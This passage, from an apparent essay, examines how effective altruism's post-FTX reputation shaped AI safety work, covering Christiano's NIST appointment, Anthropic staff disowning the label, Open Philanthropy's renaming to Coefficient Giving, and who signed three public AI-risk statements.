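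Other outlets made the story sound more certain. Within a week, The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* described "a mutiny brewing" at NIST. It was only repeating the earlier article, but someone who read both might have thought that two newsrooms had confirmed the revolt.

Raimondo still named Christiano head of AI safety on 16 April 2024, as one of five additions to the institute's leadership, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. His job was to design and run tests of the most advanced models, particularly for abilities that could threaten national security. A journalist who looked for public signs that NIST employees were thinking of leaving found none. The Commerce Department does not comment on staffing, so people could have left quietly, but a large walkout of well-known scientists would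 have been difficult to hide.

Even if the threats were real, it is unclear what the staff objected to. VentureBeat stressed Christiano's links to effective altruism. Ars Technica, in an article quoted in Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute*, attributed the opposition to his "AI doomer" views. Scientists could also resent an effectively political appointment made hurriedly and without consulting them, whatever the candidate believed.

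Headlines and articles simplified Christiano's views by giving his estimate of the chance of "doom" as 50%. In a blog post, he had estimated a 46% chance that humanity would somehow irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI, which includes outcomes where people survive, and a 22% chance of AI taking over. He warned that these numbers were guesses and advised readers not to defer to them. A measurement scientist might reasonably find that candor refreshing or object to the estimates because they were guesses.

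Two prominent AI researchers criticised the appointment or the appointee under their own names, but neither was commenting on the FTX fraud or OpenAI's board. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, blamed the executive order, which she said had directed NIST "to worry about these fantasy scenarios". Timnit Gebru, who had attacked AI safety before FTX fell, mocked Christiano's estimates and called LessWrong, where he had posted them, a "cult forum".

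VentureBeat itself brought up FTX only to explain effective altruism, which it said many people saw as a cult-like group that Bankman-Fried had made famous. It didn't mention a more direct connection, which The Batch had reported in December 2022: the Future Fund had given $1.25 million to Christiano's own organisation, the Alignment Research Center. If anger about the fraud had driven the opposition, a leaker who wanted to stop the appointment would probably have mentioned that grant. The omission suggests that the sources either didn't know about it or thought Christiano's beliefs would do him more harm.

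The NIST case is still the best reported example of a link to effective altruism causing trouble for a technical AI safety researcher. We could learn more from it about ML researchers if we knew how many of the unhappy employees worked on machine learning, and whether they would have accepted a candidate such as Geoffrey Hinton, who is also very worried about AI but did not come from the movement.

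## Public association: who disowns the label and who signs for the cause

Christiano's critics were the ones who brought up his ties to effective altruism. People describing their own ties sometimes play them down, even when the ties are well known. Yet hundreds of people who work on AI have signed statements about its dangers, and the organisers of those statements had effective altruist donors. Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, has done both. She signed a statement in May 2023 about the risk of human extinction from AI, and in 2025 she told Wired that she did not identify with the terminology of effective altruism.

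### What Anthropic's staff told Wired

When Wired asked about Anthropic's connections to the movement, Amodei answered that she was "not the expert on effective altruism" and that it seemed to her "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, a philosopher who joined the company early, had met effective altruists there but thought the movement was "not a theme of the organization or anything".

Many effective altruists found this hard to take seriously. Fortune (2025) reported that Amodei is married to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025 to work on safety strategy. Their 2017 wedding website described them both as "excited about effective altruism". Askell was the 67th person to sign Giving What We Can's pledge and was once married to MacAskill. She also displays the pledge on her own website, so she seems to have made little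 effort to hide the connection.

A self-described effective altruist who works at Anthropic replied on the movement's forum that many colleagues also call themselves effective altruists. The employee thought the company was far closer to the movement than almost any other large firm, but far less close than an actual effective altruist organisation. The employee found the two quotations misleading on their own, but had some sympathy for anyone whose interview a journalist searches for the most embarrassing line. Amodei has since given a more careful answer, comparing herself to someone who overlaps with a political ideology in some ways but has no political affiliation. Some forum members thought this answer was warmer and more accurate, while others thought it was the same public relations, worded better.

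Neither woman is an ordinary ML researcher, and a company president has to think about customers, investors and officials. Her answer is evidence of the harm she thinks the name would do to Anthropic. Part of that harm would presumably be to its standing with ML researchers, whom it wants to hire, but nobody outside the company can say how large a part.

### Why people avoid the name

An essayist on the movement's forum treated the two interviews as examples of a wider habit. People who would happily have called themselves effective altruists before November 2022 now call themselves "EA-adjacent", meaning they share the movement's ideas or social circles but don't use its name. The essayist attributed this to trauma. Effective altruists had watched something like a student philosophy club grow into a movement with more than $40 billion behind it, then lost over half the money and their most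 famous supporter in a few days. Because the movement was central to their own lives, they assumed everyone else blamed it too, when most outsiders had barely heard of it. The essayist thought timid communications advice and an exaggerated fear of guilt by association had made the problem worse.

The essayist admitted that this was speculation. Rethink Priorities' polls support one part of it, since only 1–2% of Americans really know what effective altruism is, but ML researchers are not typical Americans. In a forum discussion of the Wired article, one commenter claimed that nobody cares about effective altruism except its members and some hostile critics. Another replied that plenty of people in Silicon Valley's AI industry think badly of it, partly because of Bankman-Fried and partly because they believe it was behind the attempt to remove Altman, which this commenter thought was false.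 The first commenter admitted overstating the point and guessed that perhaps 20% of people in technology recognise the name.

Readers of the essay suggested several other reasons for avoiding the label. One had dropped it before FTX fell, after deciding the movement's leaders had handled a complaint badly. This reader thought FTX could easily have led others to do the same, because the leaders had either ignored warnings about Bankman-Fried or failed to notice anything wrong. Someone who leaves for this reason is angry with the leaders and may not care what outsiders think.

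The same reader also suspected that people were confused about what the label covers. Calling yourself an effective altruist can be like telling someone who has only met Mormons that you are a Christian. A newcomer who discovered the movement well after the fraud agreed with many of its core principles but vowed at a first meetup never to use the name in public. The newcomer expected outsiders to picture somebody who reads a lot of blog posts and works in tech or finance.

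Disagreement about AI policy is a better explanation in Anthropic's case. Many effective altruists think it is an open question whether anyone should try to build artificial general intelligence, but Anthropic has already decided to try. Some of the company's fiercest opponents are effective altruists. An Anthropic executive could therefore have good reason to refuse the label even if Bankman-Fried had been honest. The same disagreement also alienates people who want to pause AI development. One campaigner for a pause had come to identify less with the movement because much of it was hostile to public campaigning and too close to the AI industry, though this campaigner still defends its principles when asked.

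The habit of avoiding the effective altruism label may predate the FTX collapse. Some effective altruists had long argued that effective altruism is a question, not an identity, and one recalled that many people in Britain who worked on its causes avoided the name before 2020. People who want to be seen as impartial judges of AI risk always have a reason not to identify with a movement.

### Evidence that could separate these reasons

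Asking people directly would not settle much, and their behaviour would be more informative. One reader of the essay listed worries about jobs, status and persuading others, then admitted that people tend to tell themselves the most flattering story.

Dated self-descriptions from a few hundred people in AI safety, such as those on personal websites and in conference biographies, could help show why people avoid the label. If avoiding it is an old habit, its use should have declined slowly or not at all, with no break in November 2022. If people fear for their reputations, its use should have dropped sharply that month, and possibly again after the OpenAI board crisis. Anger at the leaders would cause a drop at the same time, so timing alone cannot separate it from fear. But a member who was embarrassed but still loyal would keep attending the conferences, giving money and using the label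 among friends, while someone who felt betrayed would probably stop doing those things too.

A survey could easily test for confusion about the label by asking a random half of respondents whether they are effective altruists and the other half which parts of the movement they agree with. If confusion is the main problem, many more people in the second group should report a connection to the movement. If the main problem is policy, whether people use the name should depend on where they work and what they think about building advanced AI, and hardly at all on how much they had to do with FTX.

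The closest evidence is Rethink Priorities' December 2022 survey, in which 38% of effective altruists said they had become less likely to associate themselves with the movement in public. This suggests a real change when FTX collapsed. But 31% had also lost substantial trust in the movement's leaders or public figures, and without knowing how much the two groups overlapped, we can't tell how much of the change was due to embarrassment and how much to anger. Amodei's shift from enthusiasm in 2017 to dismissal in 2025 is also hard to attribute to one cause, because both scandals and the founding of a company with its own position on AI happened in between.

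Fear for their reputation probably still explains much of why people disown the effective altruist label. Several of the other reasons depend on that fear, because people wouldn't mind being mistaken for a typical effective altruist if typical effective altruists were widely admired. One forum member made the same point about people who play down their ties for political reasons, arguing that if the brand were excellent, they would have a tactical reason to use it.

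### Open Philanthropy's new name

Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. The reasons it gave were about donors, not about disowning the movement. According to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), many outsiders thought Open Philanthropy was just another name for Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, when it wanted to advise other rich people too. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in the accompanying essay from Coefficient Giving (2025) that it directed more than $100 million from other donors in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025.

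There were smaller reasons too. The word "open" referred partly to an early practice of publishing notes from nearly every conversation with an expert, which the staff had given up as the organisation grew. Some journalists had also thought the organisation was part of OpenAI, and some would-be grantees had mistaken it for George Soros's Open Society Foundations.

Neither announcement mentions effective altruism or FTX. On the movement's forum, though, a staff member promised that the funder's relations with effective altruism would not change and that it would keep supporting groups such as the Centre for Effective Altruism. A funder might do this to reassure existing allies without alarming new donors, but forum members were also the people most likely to ask, so the difference is weak evidence of that motive.

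Open Philanthropy's change of name to Coefficient Giving would have been an odd form of damage control. The old name didn't mention effective altruism, and the new one contains the word "efficient", which recalls the movement's best-known concern. The leadership only began debating a change in February 2025, more than two years after FTX fell. The change hasn't kept journalists from mentioning the connection either. Soon afterwards Transformer, a publication that Coefficient Giving funds, gave both names when it described the organization as perhaps the most prominent funder associated with effective altruism.

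Coefficient Giving also made a less noticed change that may matter more for AI safety. It turned its programmes into separate funds that outside donors can join, and split its old programme for recruiting people to work on catastrophic risks between a fund for AI and another that supports, among other things, effective altruist work on such risks. The same staff do the same work, but a donor who cares about AI and dislikes effective altruism can now more easily fund one without the other. The movement's leaders and AI safety experts were asking for roughly this separation in 2023.

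### Three statements about AI

Signing a public statement about superhuman AI takes more courage than avoiding a label, because it can expose a professor to ridicule from colleagues. Signatures are therefore some of the best available evidence of who is willing to be associated with the cause. Several such statements have appeared since FTX collapsed. Of the three below, one came before the OpenAI board crisis and two came after.

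| Subject and date | Organiser | Signatures | Professors of AI or computer science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk, 30 May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | More than 350 at launch | About 65 of the 190 or so people on a later copy of the list |
| Superintelligence, 22 October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Almost 65,000 soon after release, 71,390 at a later count | No count available |
| Anthropic, 18 November 2026 | Center for AI Safety | 92 names at launch, more than 1,000 by 24 November | Nine of the 92 |

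The lists give people's jobs but not their donors or friends, so the last column is only an upper limit on the number of ML academics without ties to effective altruism. Nobody appears to have worked out the real number, which would depend heavily on the definition of a tie. For example, Stuart Russell signed in 2023, after Open Philanthropy had paid to launch his centre at Berkeley. Roger Grosse of Toronto and Samuel Bowman of New York University signed while also working at Anthropic. Excluding everyone with a grant from an effective altruist donor would remove many of the academics who work on AI safety, because those donors fund so much of the field.

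### The extinction statement of 2023

The signatories of the first, one-sentence statement agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers among them. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No one from Meta's leadership signed. The organisers confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

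The Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk* six and a half months after FTX filed for bankruptcy and three months after Open Philanthropy recommended a $1.4 million grant to the center. If the fraud had made AI safety untouchable for ML academics, the organisers could hardly have collected their signatures. The longer list of signatories also includes Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and the philosopher Peter Singer, whose ideas inspired much of effective altruism, so anyone who read it could see the connection to that movement.

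An awkward association does little harm to famous people, so Hinton's signature is weak evidence of what a younger researcher would risk. But about 18 of the 65 professors were assistant professors, who mostly lack tenure and depend on the good opinion of senior colleagues. Research on scandals suggests that they should have been among the most easily scared away from signing. They may not have known who funded the Center for AI Safety, though, in which case they had no reason to stay away.

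The 65 didn't decide independently, either. Nine of them, including Hinton, were at the University of Toronto. Professors probably heard about the statement from colleagues and found it easier to sign after an eminent colleague had. The organisers intended something like this. They wrote that experts found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the statement was meant to create "common knowledge" of how many took those risks seriously. In other words, they wanted to help people who kept quiet only because they expected their colleagues to disapprove. A successful statement of this kind can gather many signatures without changing anyone's private opinion.

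The sentence was also short enough for people with very different views to accept. Altman, Mira Murati, Ilya Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo all signed it, and six months later Sutskever and D'Angelo voted to dismiss Altman. Concern about extinction evidently didn't divide OpenAI's board into an effective altruist camp and a commercial one. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed without fully agreeing with the sentence. He explained on his blog that he had focused on the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war and not on the word "extinction", but his name stayed on the list.

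The 350 signatories were a small share of the profession. When AI Impacts ran its survey in October 2023, it had working addresses for 18,459 researchers. If every signatory had been one of them, they would have made up less than 2%. Yet at least 38% of the survey's respondents saw a 10% or greater chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Unless those respondents were wildly unrepresentative, most of the ML researchers who were worried in 2023 did not sign. Some may have disliked effective altruists, petitions in general or the wording of this one, and others may never have been invited.

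### Superintelligence and Anthropic

The second statement's signatories went much further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025) notes that Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which ran the statement, so the institute also has a link to effective altruist money.

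Hinton, Bengio and Russell again signed a public statement, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, so the board crisis hadn't persuaded them to avoid this kind of advocacy. According to the institute, eight Nobel laureates and the computer scientist Andrew Yao also signed. The total number of signatures isn't a useful measure of ML researchers' opinion, because members of the public could sign. When the count stood at 71,390, it included 5,000 signatures from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

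Some signatories were careful about what they had endorsed. In a comment quoted by The Daily Beast, Russell wrote that the demand was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. He was distancing himself from an extreme reading of the demand, not from effective altruism.

The third statement is the strangest, because AI safety advocates aimed it at Anthropic, the company most closely identified with AI safety. *The MisAnthropic Statement* appeared the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. It says that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accuses the company of using its safety branding to attract investors and staff while weakening its own promises. It does not mention effective altruism, but it ends by rejecting the pursuit of power "in the name of the greater good", which is close to what people said about Bankman-Fried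 in 2022.

The Center for AI Safety acknowledged in its newsletter that it led the effort (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*), but in its press release it said only that it had "joined a rare coalition". The coalition was unusual. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, found safety researchers, AI ethicists, open-source advocates and accelerationists on the list, including Guillaume Verdon, who founded the accelerationist movement under the name Beff Jezos.

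Émile Torres, whose writing Timnit Gebru had drawn on, signed as an "Anti-TESCREAL Activist", using the signature itself to keep a distance from effective altruism. TESCREAL is Torres and Gebru's acronym for a group of ideologies that includes effective altruism and longtermism. Torres's name nevertheless appears on the same page as those of Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Dan Hendrycks. Thomas Dietterich, who had turned down AI Impacts' survey over its "AI-doomer" questions, also signed.

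These critics have not necessarily been won over. The signatories wrote that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control and races to build it anyway, but they did not assert the danger themselves. Someone who thinks the warning is nonsense could sign in good conscience, because a company that ignores its own warning is still hypocritical. Other signatories had commercial reasons to dislike Anthropic. Igor Babuschkin, for instance, co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company. The statement does show that hostility to effective altruism doesn't always stop people from cooperating with AI safety organisations, at least when they share an opponent.

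The drop in the share of AI and computer science academics, from 65 out of 190 signatories to nine out of 92, is poor evidence that ML academics have turned away from AI safety since 2023. The organisers of the third statement also sought out lawyers, mathematicians and novelists. Professors also have students who want jobs at Anthropic, which gives them a reason to stay out of a quarrel with the company but was no reason to avoid signing a sentence about extinction. Three of the nine (David Krueger, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Paul Rosenbloom) were also on the 2023 list, and at least four work on AI safety themselves, so very few are newly persuaded outsiders.

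### The people who did not sign

As with the OpenAI staff letter, signatures show who signed but not why. Refusals to sign, like refusals of grants, leave no record, so we can't distinguish a professor who deleted the 2023 invitation because she despised effective altruists from one who missed it while on holiday. Even a professor who explained her refusal in public might give a more respectable reason, such as vague wording, than dislike of the people involved.

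If the Center for AI Safety kept a record of which academics it asked to sign its 2023 statement, it could publish the share who agreed and compare that share between academics who had previously dealt with effective altruist donors and those who had not. For its next statement, it could mention its funders in a random half of the invitations, much as AI Impacts varied the logos on its 2022 survey.
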